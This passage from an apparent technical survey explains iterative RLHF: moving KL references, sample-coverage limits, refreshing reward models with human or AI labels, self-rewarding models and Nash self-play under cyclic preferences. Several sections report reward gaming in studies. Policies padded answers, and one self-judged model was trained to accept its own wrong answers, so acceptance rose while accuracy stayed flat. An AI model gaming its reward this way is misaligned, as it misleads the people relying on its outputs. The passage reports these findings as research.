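KL(π† ‖ π_{k+1}) = KL(π† ‖ π_k) − E_π†[r]/β + log E_πₖ[exp(r/β)]

Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, says that the last term is at most E_πₖ[r]/β + Δ²/(8β²), where Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest rewards. Rearranging gives

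E_π†[r] − E_πₖ[r] ≤ β·[KL(π† ‖ π_k) − KL(π† ‖ π_{k+1})] + Δ²/(8β)

When we add this up over the stages, each KL in the brackets cancels against the next, leaving only the first and the last. The last is never negative, so we can drop it. Shu and colleagues also allow for inexact stages. Let ε_k be the extra distance from π† at which stage k actually ends, compared with the exact update. Then

Σ (E_π†[r] − E_πₖ[r]) ≤ β·KL(π† ‖ π_0) + K·Δ²/(8β) + β·Σ ε_k

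The first term comes from starting far from a good policy, and it grows with β because a larger β makes the steps smaller, so they cover the distance more slowly. The second comes from taking large steps. If π† always gives C, the bound for two exact stages in the example is 3.0 + 1.0 = 4.0, and the actual total shortfall is 2.84. With the best β and no errors, the average shortfall per stage falls in proportion to 1/√K.

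That is slower than the 1/K in the bound from Huang and colleagues, because regret is measured on each stage's reward before the policy has trained on it. The argument still works, however, if the reward changes between stages, since each line uses only one stage's reward. But the guarantee applies only to the rewards used in training, so if they are wrong, a small regret shows only that the policy did well on the wrong rewards.

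### What changes with a finite number of samples

If K stages only reproduce a single stage at β/K, a developer who could optimise exactly would have no reason to use several stages instead of lowering β. But real training uses a limited number of sampled responses, and it cannot reinforce a response that is never sampled.

Shu and colleagues calculate exactly what missing responses cost. Let S be the set of sampled responses for a prompt, and consider policies that give only responses in S. The best of them is the optimal policy π* restricted to S and rescaled. Its score on the KL-regularised objective falls short of the optimum by

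β·log(1/π*(S))

where π*(S) is the probability that the optimal policy gives to the whole set. This follows from the derivation of π*, in which any policy's shortfall is β times its KL from π*.

In the example with β = 1, a sample containing A and B but not C has π*(S) = 0.79, and the shortfall in the objective is 0.24. For the target at β = 0.5, where C should have more than half the probability, the shortfall is 0.36. Training for longer on the same sample does not reduce it. The formula is exact only for policies that never give an unsampled response, so a neural network may do better or worse than it implies.

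A sharper target is also harder to estimate even when the sample contains every response. Learning the target from the SFT policy's samples requires weighting each sample by π*(y)/π_0(y), and a few samples with large weights can dominate the result. The usual measure of this problem is the effective sample size, the number of samples divided by the average squared weight. For a single stage at β = 0.5, 100 samples are equivalent to about 17 drawn from the target. Two stages at β = 1 reach the same policy, and 100 samples are equivalent to about 58 in the first stage and 61 in the second. The problem is worse when good answers are rare. If the SFT policy passes a check 1% of the time and the target should pass 90% of the time, 100 samples are equivalent to no more than about 1.2.

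Refreshing the samples between stages can also help find the good answers. Ten responses from the SFT policy include C at least once with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40. If five come from the SFT policy and five from the policy after one exact update, the probability is 1 − 0.95⁵ × 0.79⁵ = 0.76. Shu and colleagues prove that, in general, exact refreshing is more likely than one-shot sampling to find a set of useful responses with the same total number of samples, provided that every response in the set has a higher reward than every response outside it and the set starts with a probability above zero.

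The gain depends heavily on the update being exact. An exact update raises the probability of C even if the first five samples missed it, which happens 77% of the time. If the policy could raise C's probability only after sampling it, the chance of finding it in ten attempts would still be 0.40. For refreshing to help find C, the policy must learn from something else that C is worth trying, such as similar answers to other prompts. Language models do generalise in this way, but the theorem assumes the result of that generalisation. Shu and colleagues show that part of the gain remains if the real sampling policy stays close to the exact one.

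A response with a probability of zero stays at zero through every stage, even if the reference policy is refreshed. A language model rarely gives any response a probability of exactly zero, but one that it would produce once in a billion samples is out of reach in practice.

### Staying close makes each step easier

Even with unlimited samples, a single stage with a weak penalty can be hard to optimise. The exact update in the example multiplies the probability of C by more than that of B, because C has the higher reward. A small gradient step from the SFT policy does the opposite, because it pushes each response in proportion to both its current probability and its advantage in reward, and B is five times as common as C. The step raises B's log-probability by about 0.29 times the step size, and C's by only 0.21 times. If B became common enough before C caught up, further steps could make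 C rarer than it was at the start.

Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse and prove that it can be severe. They construct a problem in which the starting policy gives the best response at least one time in six. When they train it using REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm behind PPO, with exact gradients, expected reward rises steadily. But the probability of the best response becomes exponentially small before it recovers, so training takes exponentially many steps. A KL penalty against the starting policy does not prevent this, because any penalty weak enough to permit a near-optimal policy also permits the collapse.

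With a moving reference, the penalty can be strong at every stage, because each stage only has to make part of the total change to the policy. Huang and colleagues prove that if every stage ends close enough to its exact target, then for most prompts the policy keeps at least half of its original probability of giving a best response. In the three-response example with two stages, each stage would have to end within about 0.0001 nats of its target, and the tolerance shrinks roughly with the square of the number of stages. Many RL recipes take only one to four gradient steps before drawing new samples, which may leave a stage far from its target.

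The paper suggests that online DPO is prone to the same collapse when it keeps the SFT policy as its reference, since it has the same optimum as the penalised objective. This is an inference, because the lower bound itself covers REINFORCE. The guarantees for complete algorithms also assume a simplified policy with fixed features and rewards that the learner can observe directly. Some practical experience agrees with the theory. ProRL, a 2025 method for long RL runs, resets the reference periodically because the penalty against a fixed reference can come to dominate the loss and slow training.

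### One-shot and refreshed runs

Shu and colleagues tested refreshing on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. Their one-shot method, BOLT, samples 8 or 16 responses per prompt from the starting model, weights each one by an estimate of π*(y)/π_0(y), and trains the model to imitate the weighted responses. The iterative version then repeats the procedure with the improved policy as both the sampling policy and the reference. For comparison, they trained with GRPO, an RL algorithm that draws fresh responses throughout training. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at the best checkpoint of each run.

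| Benchmark and model | Before training | GRPO | One-shot BOLT | Iterative BOLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B | 48.29 | 53.17 | 54.44 | 55.46 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 87.72 | 90.01 | 90.67 | 91.69 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3.5-9B | 92.03 | 93.81 | 95.12 | 96.39 |
| HumanEval (programming), Qwen3.5-9B | 89.39 | 90.75 | 92.39 | 94.13 |

The iterative version scored higher every time, by 1.0 to 1.7 points. Longer training on the original samples did not close the gap. On GSM8K, the one-shot run with the 9-billion-parameter model peaked after 16,000 steps and had lost its entire gain by 24,000, while the iterative run fell from 96.39 to 94.37. The one-shot run with the 8-billion-parameter model levelled off.

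Each result comes from a single run, and the differences are small. One point on GSM8K is about 13 of 1,319 problems. A separate one-shot run of the smallest model, on a single GPU, differed from the main run by up to 1.8 points at the same checkpoint, which is more than the GSM8K gain from refreshing. Fresh samples also cannot fully explain the rankings, since GRPO used them throughout and still finished behind one-shot BOLT in all four comparisons.

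Shu and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison did not match the two versions' budgets. The targets also differed, because K rounds with a moving reference have the same target as one-shot training with β/K. The iterative runs may have done better because they trained on new responses, because their effective penalty was weaker, or both. A one-shot run at β/K would have helped to separate these explanations. The rewards also came from answer checkers, so the runs do not test what happens when a moving reference carries a reward model's errors from one stage into the next.

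## How are the intermediate reward functions refined?

A reward function improves between stages only if new information enters it. New human comparisons of the current policy's answers are the most direct source, because they cover the answers that the reward function must distinguish during the next optimisation. Labels from a frozen reward model or from the policy itself cost far less, but they can repeat old mistakes and sometimes amplify them.

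### Why an early reward model struggles with later answers

Reward models rank good answers less accurately than ordinary ones. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested Anthropic's reward models on pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, and accuracy fell as they raised it. They say this is because differences between good answers are subtler, the training data contain few very good answers, and two answers that both score highly are usually close in quality.

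More labels on the SFT policy's answers would not fully solve this. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a reward model cannot match human judgement everywhere, so training makes it fit best on the kinds of answers in its data. Suppose a reward model could score answers only by length. Many of the SFT policy's answers stop too early, so longer ones tend to win and the model learns to reward length. After a stage of training, every answer is complete and the longest ones are padded. The best length-based score would now favour short answers, but the model could not learn this from any number of labels on the SFT policy's answers.

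Labelling the current policy's answers would reduce the mismatch between those answers and the ones used to train the reward model. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from an error bound that includes a term for this mismatch, but it gives no rule for how many labels to collect.

Ackermann and colleagues tried a cheaper remedy. They kept the old labels but retrained the reward model with each pair weighted by how much more often the current policy would produce it:

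w = π(y_w|x)·π(y_l|x) / [π_0(y_w|x)·π_0(y_l|x)]

In the three-response example, after one exact stage, a comparison of B with C is weighted by a factor of 6.6 and a comparison of A with B by a factor of 0.89. On a summarisation task with a gold reward model as the judge, a 1-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time after three such stages, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO.

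It is unclear how much of this came from the weights. The method also moved the reference between stages, and in a single-run comparison that change alone raised PPO from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%. To keep a few pairs from dominating, the researchers raised the weights to the power 0.001, so a pair that is a million times more likely under the new policy counts only 1.4% more. Weighting also can't help if the old data contain no comparison of B with C.

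### Anthropic's weekly cycle

Bai and colleagues collected new labels instead. Crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models and, at each turn, chose the more helpful of two responses. Anthropic trained the best policy it could on the labels so far and put it into the chat interface. It then mixed the new comparisons with the old ones and retrained both the reward model and the policy from scratch. It repeated this roughly once a week for about five weeks. RL narrows the range of a policy's answers, so Anthropic kept several versions in the interface at once to vary the data.

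The KL penalty had little effect in these runs. It typically subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward, since β was 0.001 and the KL was typically below 100 nats. Keeping the reward model accurate therefore depended mainly on the new labels.

| Dataset | Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons | Accuracy of final reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Starting policy | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
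| Rejection sampling | Best of several answers (usually 16) from the starting policy | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| Online | Successive RLHF policies | 22,000 | None | 67% |

The final reward model rated the online responses best of the three sets and the base responses worst. High-scoring responses had been scarce in the base data, but there were now many more from which a reward model could learn finer distinctions. Even so, the final model was least accurate on the online comparisons, although it was trained on others like them.

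Crowdworkers compared policies by chatting with two at once, and Anthropic converted their choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess. One point of reward corresponds to 174 Elo points. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies trained with online data to those trained on static data (the base and rejection-sampling sets), but the online policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings.

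Anthropic therefore ran a controlled test with two 52-billion-parameter policies, trained for helpfulness with identical settings. One used the 44,000 base comparisons, and the other used about 15,000 comparisons from each of the base, rejection-sampling and online datasets. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second, so the source of the responses mattered as well as the number of labels. The test does not separate the effect of the online data from that of the rejection-sampling data. The researchers also thought the crowdworkers had probably improved during the project, which would have made the later labels better regardless of which models wrote the responses.

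The reward model predicted larger Elo gains than the crowdworkers' choices showed. Much of the gap came from how Anthropic made the prediction. During training, the reward model scored single replies added to conversations that other models had written, whereas in the crowdworker tests the competing policies wrote every turn. When the researchers scored the crowdworkers' conversations instead, the predicted gains shrank considerably.

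The paper also considers whether reward differences add up. If one policy leads a second by 2 points and the second leads a third by 2, adding the differences gives the first a predicted win rate of 98% against the third, which may be too high. But counting only which of each pair scored higher, and not by how much, made little difference, and the reward model still favoured the later policies more than people did.

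### A reward model retrained on new human labels

Anthropic's cycle and the two Llama procedures all retrained the reward model on new human comparisons, so each stage added information about what people think of answers the policy had only recently begun to give.

This corrects overrated answers more reliably than underrated ones. A policy gives an overrated answer often, so annotators soon see it and mark it down. Suppose instead that, in the three-response example, a few unlucky comparisons give C a reward of −4 when it should be 2. After optimisation, the policy gives C less than once in a thousand answers. Only about one pair in 750 then compares C with a different response, so annotators rarely make the comparisons that would correct its reward.

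New labels also cannot correct mistakes that annotators keep making. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken web links, and they agreed with the company's researchers on only about 63% of comparisons. If annotators reward such links at every stage, retraining on their labels makes the policy more likely to produce them.

### A reward model trained once and reused

A frozen reward model, like the one in Dong and colleagues' iterative DPO, adds no new information about human preferences between rounds. If the reward model scores some kind of answer too highly, the next batch contains more of those answers, and the reward model labels them as preferred again.

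In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) tested how long a frozen reward model stays useful. One copy of a language model, the Challenger, learns to write tasks that a second copy, the Solver, handles badly. The Solver learns to answer them well, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model scores its answers. The full method also trains the reward model at each iteration, and with it a 4-billion-parameter Solver improved through all ten iterations. With the reward model frozen, the Solver kept pace for three iterations and then levelled off. It finished 1.7 points lower on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points lower on open-ended ones.

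Chu and colleagues labelled the new training pairs for the reward model without human annotators. They assumed that the Solver's answer is better than the Challenger's, and that an answer assembled from solved subtasks is better than one written directly. Claude Opus 4.8, which they used to check these assumptions, agreed with the first in 88% of pairs at the start and about 66% later. It agreed with the second in only 21% of pairs at first and 70% to 80% towards the end. Many of the early labels were therefore probably wrong, but the combination still worked better than a frozen model.

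A changing judge may also make training less stable because the target moves, though *What Is Missing* (2026) offers this only as a hypothesis.

AI labels may also be weakest where human feedback would add most. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model compared answers written with and without user feedback. It preferred the answer written with feedback 87.7% of the time on problems it could fix on its own, but 72.2% of the time on problems it needed the feedback to fix.

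### The policy's implicit reward

After DPO training, the implicit reward β log(π/π_ref) can score new answers without a separate reward model. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2025) builds a method on this idea.

With exact optimisation, the implicit reward teaches the policy nothing. Put it into the formula for the optimum, with the same reference and β, and the result is

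π_ref · exp(log(π/π_ref)) = π

which is the policy that supplied the reward. If the current policy becomes the new reference, its log ratio to the old one doubles, along with any errors in it. Recording only which answer scored higher also exaggerates the reward, because a lead of 1, which should win 73% of comparisons, becomes a certain win. Any real improvement has to come from generalisation, where the policy's scores are accurate for answers that the original labels did not cover.

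*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simpler self-reward, the log-probability that the current policy gives to an answer. With the current policy as the reference and β = 1, each exact stage squares the probabilities and rescales them. In the three-response example, the probability of A rises from 0.70 to 0.88, even though A is the worst answer. This training helps when the policy's most common answer is usually right, and otherwise reinforces mistakes. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, found the same problem in RL with rewards based on a model's confidence. Confident mistakes received too much reward, and the errors compounded. They propose combining rewards from several different models to weaken the loop.

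### A model that judges its own answers

A language model can also judge answers explicitly, by following written evaluation instructions. This may draw on knowledge that the model does not use when writing an answer. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of instruction following and 1,630 examples of judging, which they had checked against human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times on a five-point scale. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a pair for DPO. Training on these pairs produced a second model, and the researchers repeated the process with it to produce a third.

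| Model | Agreement with human rankings | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction examples only | 65.1% | – | – |
| Iteration 1: judging examples added | 78.7% | 9.9% | 1,092 |
| Iteration 2: first self-judged pairs | 80.4% | 15.4% | 1,552 |
| Iteration 3: second self-judged pairs | 81.7% | 20.4% | 2,552 |

The model became better at both answering and judging. Most of the improvement in judging came from the judging examples that contained human information, which raised its agreement with people by 13.6 points. The two self-judged stages added 3.0 points. The answers also more than doubled in length, which may explain part of the higher win rate, since AI judges tend to favour longer answers. Mathematics and logical reasoning improved little. Yuan and colleagues ran only three iterations and expected the gains to level off.

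Later work extended the method. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual steps of a mathematical solution, because earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly in mathematics. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to make the different reward signals within one model agree.

Some tests have been encouraging. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter policy that judged its own answers did nearly as well on four open-ended benchmarks as one trained with judges of up to 30 billion parameters. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) trained a judge of image-related answers on its own synthetic data for four iterations. The first iteration improved the judge by 10% on average, and later iterations improved it by about 3% each.

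Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, shows how self-judging can fail. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered school mathematics problems without step-by-step reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. It then judged its answers without seeing the correct solutions, and was trained with DPO to prefer those it accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's acceptance rate did not inflate.

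Judges from other model families also accepted many of the new wrong answers. Even a panel of three judges who all had to agree accepted 55% of them, so replacing the self-judge with another model would not have been enough.

The gap between acceptance and accuracy cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong. When the policy reasoned step by step and got 84% of answers right, the gap after self-training was only 9 points. This helps reconcile Zhou's result with the more favourable ones, since self-judging is riskiest on tasks where the policy is often wrong.

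Zhou made the judge write down its own solution before assessing the answer. The judge then accepted 1% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when Zhou merely told it to recompute the solution. The method requires a judge that can solve the task and a final answer that a program can match, so it does not transfer directly to essays or advice.

### Optimising against a range of plausible rewards

All four sources normally give the optimiser a single reward function, even when the labels leave much undecided. Jia (2026), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, instead keeps a set of plausible rewards. The method, PbPO, includes every reward function that explains the labels nearly as well as the best one does, with log-likelihood within a margin ζ of the maximum. Call this set R_k. The policy for stage k is

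π_k = argmax_π min_{r ∈ R_k} ( E_π[r] − E_{π_{k−1}}[r] )

The inner minimum is a candidate policy's smallest gain over the previous policy under any plausible reward. The outer maximum is taken over candidate policies, so the new policy is the one whose smallest gain is largest. Keeping the previous policy would give a gain of zero under every reward, so this maximum is never negative. If the true reward is in the plausible set, the new policy is therefore at least as good as the previous one.

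In the earlier case, C is really no better than A but won all three of its comparisons with A by luck. Suppose ζ = 3 and many labels have established that B's reward is 1 higher than A's. The plausible rewards for C then run from −0.54 upwards, which includes the true value of 0. Giving C more probability would do badly if its reward were −0.54, and giving it less would do badly if its reward were high. The policy with the best worst case therefore leaves C at 0.05 and moves all of A's probability to B. This raises the expected true reward from 0.25 to 0.95, whereas ordinary optimisation against the reward that overrated C lowered it to 0.17. The large move to B is possible because this objective has no KL penalty.

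PbPO collects labels on pairs of answers, one from the previous policy and one from an exploring policy. It trains the exploring policy to give answers unlike those already compared, which could bring underrated answers back into the data. Searching all plausible rewards is infeasible for a neural network, so Jia trains one reward model to fit the labels while keeping the new policy's estimated gain small, and alternates this with policy updates.

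Jia tested PbPO over 300 rounds of data collection, with GPT-4 supplying the labels. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 48.4 | 63.6 |
| One-shot DPO | 49.7 | 65.9 |
| Online DPO | 50.8 | 67.2 |
| Online PPO | 49.9 | 67.6 |
| PbPO, reward for the whole answer | 57.1 | 71.8 |
| PbPO, reward for each token | 57.6 | 72.4 |

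Removing the exploring policy lowered PbPO's benchmark results, and replacing the worst-case objective with ordinary reward modelling lowered them more. These benchmarks have correct answers, so they do not measure whether people would prefer PbPO's responses.

### How new comparisons correct an overrated answer

New labels can also correct the reward for C under the ordinary KL-regularised objective. After the first stage, C has a fitted reward of 4, and the policy produces it 66% of the time. If we draw 100 pairs from this policy, about 23 contain C and A, and 22 contain C and B, far more than the SFT policy would have produced.

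Suppose C wins 11 of the 23 comparisons with A and 6 of the 22 with B, close to what its true reward of 0 predicts. Add the three lucky wins from the first stage and keep the rewards of A and B at 0 and 1. The best-fitting reward c for C then satisfies

26·σ(c) + 22·σ(c − 1) = 20

The left side is C's expected number of wins under the Bradley-Terry model, and the right side is its actual number, 14 against A and 6 against B. The solution is c ≈ 0.10. The table shows the policy after a second stage with β = 1 and the SFT policy as the reference, and the result if the frozen reward model labels the same pairs instead.

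| Source of new labels | Fitted reward of C | Final probability of C | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Frozen reward model | About 4 | About 0.66 | About 0.17 |

With human labels, the three lucky wins remain in the data, but they are now only 3 of the 48 comparisons that involve C.

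## What changes when preferences do not fit a single reward function?

When people's pooled preferences form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, no reward function can reproduce them. Training then needs another goal, such as a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Training in stages helps reach that goal because updating the reference policy removes a bias that a fixed reference leaves in place. However, experiments have not yet shown that cycles in human preferences make training without a reward function better than reward-based iterative training.

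### Three responses in a circle

Suppose a third of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Each person is consistent, yet two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Voting theorists call this cycle the Condorcet paradox. No reward function can agree with all three majorities, because it would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, when there are no ties, some reward function agrees with every majority if and only if there is no such cycle.

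A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison gives all three responses the same reward, so KL-regularised training leaves the reference policy unchanged. With unequal numbers, the fitted reward depends on which policy supplied the pairs. If they come from the reference policy used earlier, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, the best-fitting rewards are 0, −0.58 and 0.17. C gets the highest reward, although most people prefer B to C. New samples at the next stage can change these rewards again even if people's preferences stay the same.

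### The preference game

Write P(π ≻ π′) for the probability that people prefer a response from policy π to one from π′. A Nash equilibrium of the preference game is a policy π* with

P(π* ≻ π) ≥ 1/2 for every policy π

In the circle, this policy gives each response a third of the time. A policy that always gave A would lose to C in two-thirds of comparisons.

Liu and colleagues show that, without ties, the equilibrium is a single response rather than a mixture exactly when a majority prefers that response to each of the others. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats them all, so the equilibrium always gives the fourth. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the response with the highest reward beats all the others, and the game has the same solution as maximising the reward.

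The KL-regularised game adds a penalty for each player:

J(π₁, π₂) = P(π₁ ≻ π₂) − β·KL(π₁ ‖ π_ref) + β·KL(π₂ ‖ π_ref)

The first player tries to raise J and the second to lower it. If we hold π₂ fixed, the first player faces the ordinary one-shot objective, with the chance of beating π₂ as the reward. At the equilibrium both players use the same policy, which satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/β)

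The policy is on both sides, because the reward for a response depends on what the policy itself tends to say.

### Moving the reference towards the equilibrium

The table solves this game for the circle with β = 0.05. After each stage, the equilibrium becomes the next reference.

| Stages completed | A | B | C | Best win rate any opponent can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 57.5% |
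| 1 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 57.2% |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 52.1% |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 51.7% |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 50.5% |

With a fixed reference, the policy would stay where stage 1 left it, still favouring A because the SFT policy did. Moving the reference at each stage lets the policy approach one-third each. Lowering β also reduces the bias. A single game at β/4 limits the best opponent's win rate to 51.8%, but is no longer equivalent to four stages at β, because the win rates change as the policy does.

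The opponent also has to change during each stage. If each stage instead trains against a frozen copy of the previous policy, the policy gives A 84% of the time after one stage, C 79% after two, C 99% after three and B 67% after five. It keeps shifting towards whichever response beats the one it last gave most often. Each stage is then the mirror-descent update from earlier, with the win rate against the previous policy as the reward.

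With small enough steps, the average of all these policies approaches the equilibrium even though the latest one does not, which is called average-iterate convergence. To use the average, a developer would have to keep every version and pick one at random for each prompt. In last-iterate convergence, the latest policy itself approaches the equilibrium.

### Magnetic Preference Optimization

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (MPO), aim for last-iterate convergence to the equilibrium of the original, unpenalised game. Their update is, in the notation used here,

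π_{k+1} = argmax_π { P(π ≻ π_k) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) − (1/η)·KL(π ‖ π_k) }

Like Lang and colleagues' update, this one penalises distance from both the previous policy and a reference, here called the magnet. The step size is η. When the policy stops changing, the last term is zero and the policy satisfies the equilibrium condition of the regularised game. That policy then becomes the new magnet.

The first part of the convergence proof shows that, within one regularised game, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the current policy shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ηβ at every step. This requires both players to update together, every response to keep a probability above zero, and η to be at most β/L², where L bounds how sharply the payoffs change with the policy. A larger β therefore allows larger steps and faster convergence, but to a more biased equilibrium. The second part proves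 that the sequence of regularised equilibria converges to an equilibrium of the original game, although the fast rate applies only within each regularised game.

Wang and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover their implementation, which saves memory by training one policy against a frozen opponent and replacing both the opponent and the magnet after a fixed number of steps. Running a stage to its optimum would produce the frozen-copy update that cycled above, although stopping each stage early may reduce this problem.

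The safety experiment trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model over three rounds, using a preference model that compares two answers directly. A separate model scored how harmful the answers were, with lower scores meaning safer answers.

| Policy | Harm score, PKU-SafeRLHF | Harm score, HH-Harmless | GPT-4o prefers it to SFT policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.37 | 11.33 | – |
| Round 1 | −3.76 | 4.93 | 51.8% |
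| Round 2 | −8.96 | −0.87 | 69.9% |
| Round 3 | −11.38 | −3.86 | 79.5% |
| No self-play, same number of prompts | −4.18 | 6.41 | 30.1% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a policy trained without self-play overfits to its opponent. MPO also did better with a moving reference than with a fixed one. They take this as support for the theory, but the weaker overall KL penalty that comes with a moving reference could also explain the improvement.

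The gains were smaller on general ability. Over four rounds, the average score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on six difficult benchmarks rose from 33.2 to 34.0. On another benchmark, MixEval-Hard, MPO beat both PPO and iterative DPO, which used a reward model trained on the same preference data. This is close to the comparison we want, but the methods also used different optimisers, and nobody measured whether the preference data contained cycles.

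### Learning the preferences in batches

MPO's theory assumes the preference probabilities are known. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) covers the case where a developer has to learn them from labels. Its method keeps the SFT policy as the reference and repeats four steps.

1. Fit a preference model to all the labels so far.
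2. Compute the equilibrium of the regularised game under that model. This policy is the main agent.
3. Find a second policy, the enhancer, whose comparisons with the main agent are the most uncertain given the data.
4. Sample one response from each policy for every prompt in a large batch, and collect labels.

At the end, the algorithm uses a validation set to choose which main agent to keep. Ye and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds and large enough batches, at least one main agent comes within any chosen ε of the equilibrium's guaranteed score in the regularised game. The number of rounds depends on how often a model that fits the old comparisons can still be wrong about new ones. The proof assumes the true preferences are among the candidates the model can represent, and that steps 2 and 3 can be solved exactly.

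Neither step is feasible for a language model, so both were approximated. The main agent was trained through self-play with IPO, a relative of DPO that does not assume Bradley-Terry preferences. The enhancer's answer was the winner of a small tournament among four of the main agent's answers. After three rounds with a 7-billion-parameter model, the policy won 78% of comparisons against a policy trained with offline IPO, as judged by the preference model that had supplied the labels. On AlpacaEval 2 it scored 17.7%, against 9.4% for offline IPO and 9.3% for offline DPO. All the competing methods were offline, so the results support collecting new data but can't show whether the game formulation was better than using a reward function.

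Ye and colleagues compared the two kinds of model directly, training both from the same Llama 3 model and data. The pairwise preference model picked the better answer in 94.8% of reasoning comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry reward model did so in 87.8%. Their accuracies on chat and safety were within two points of each other. The pairwise model reads both answers together, which may make reasoning mistakes easier to spot, so its advantage need not come from cyclic preferences.

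*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) continues this line of work with a method that explores without training a preference model or solving a min-max problem in each round. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) changes the game so that the players move in turn. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies self-play to models that generate images.

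### Do self-play methods beat reward-based ones?

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), an overview, cites a direct comparison from the original work on Nash learning. On summarisation, the Nash policy won 59.8% of comparisons with the same model trained by RLHF. The overview identifies the harder min-max optimisation as the drawback.

The most detailed recent test is of Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), a 2024 method whose theoretical version has average-iterate convergence. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt DNO's practical version, a form of iterative DPO with a moving reference. At each stage, the policy wrote five answers per prompt, and GPT-4o added a sixth and scored all six from 0 to 6. Answers with clearly different scores became preference pairs.

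Over three stages, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, while offline DPO reached 37.0%. In a separate set of runs, removing GPT-4o's answers from the candidates lowered the result from 43.9% to 37.0%, so much of the gain may have come from a stronger model's answers. GPT-4o was also the judge. A Mistral model trained the same way wrote answers more than five times as long as before.

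This experiment could hardly have tested cyclic preferences, because GPT-4o gave each answer a single score. Ranking by score cannot produce a cycle, so the new pairs for each prompt were always consistent with some reward function. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how the method handles cycles. Their online DPO baseline, which they tuned little, ended below the starting model, and they draw no conclusion from it. The published AlpacaEval 2 scores they cite, 42.6% for INPO (a Nash method) and 44.7% for SimPO (an offline method that assumes a reward), do not settle the matter either, because the two methods started from different models.

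### How cyclic are real preferences?

Liu and colleagues argue that majority cycles are almost inevitable. In their model, each labeller draws a ranking at random, with better responses more likely to rank high. For a fixed number of labellers, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. But the pairwise preferences of the whole population in this model follow Bradley-Terry exactly, so a single reward function can describe them. The cycles come from asking a limited number of people.

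The effect is small in human votes. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous answers from pairs of chatbots. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. But the best single reward lost only 0.0034 bits of information per vote, or about 0.0013 after allowing for noise, out of a possible 1 bit. These votes rank whole chatbots across many prompts and users, so cycles among answers to one prompt could be larger or smaller.

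AI judges can be less consistent. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested them on sets of three long answers and found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. These cycles weaken the case for game-based training when AI supplies the labels, because they may be judging errors that training should ignore. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) treats consistency as a sign of a more capable judge, partly because researchers lack a curated dataset of cyclic human preferences to test against.

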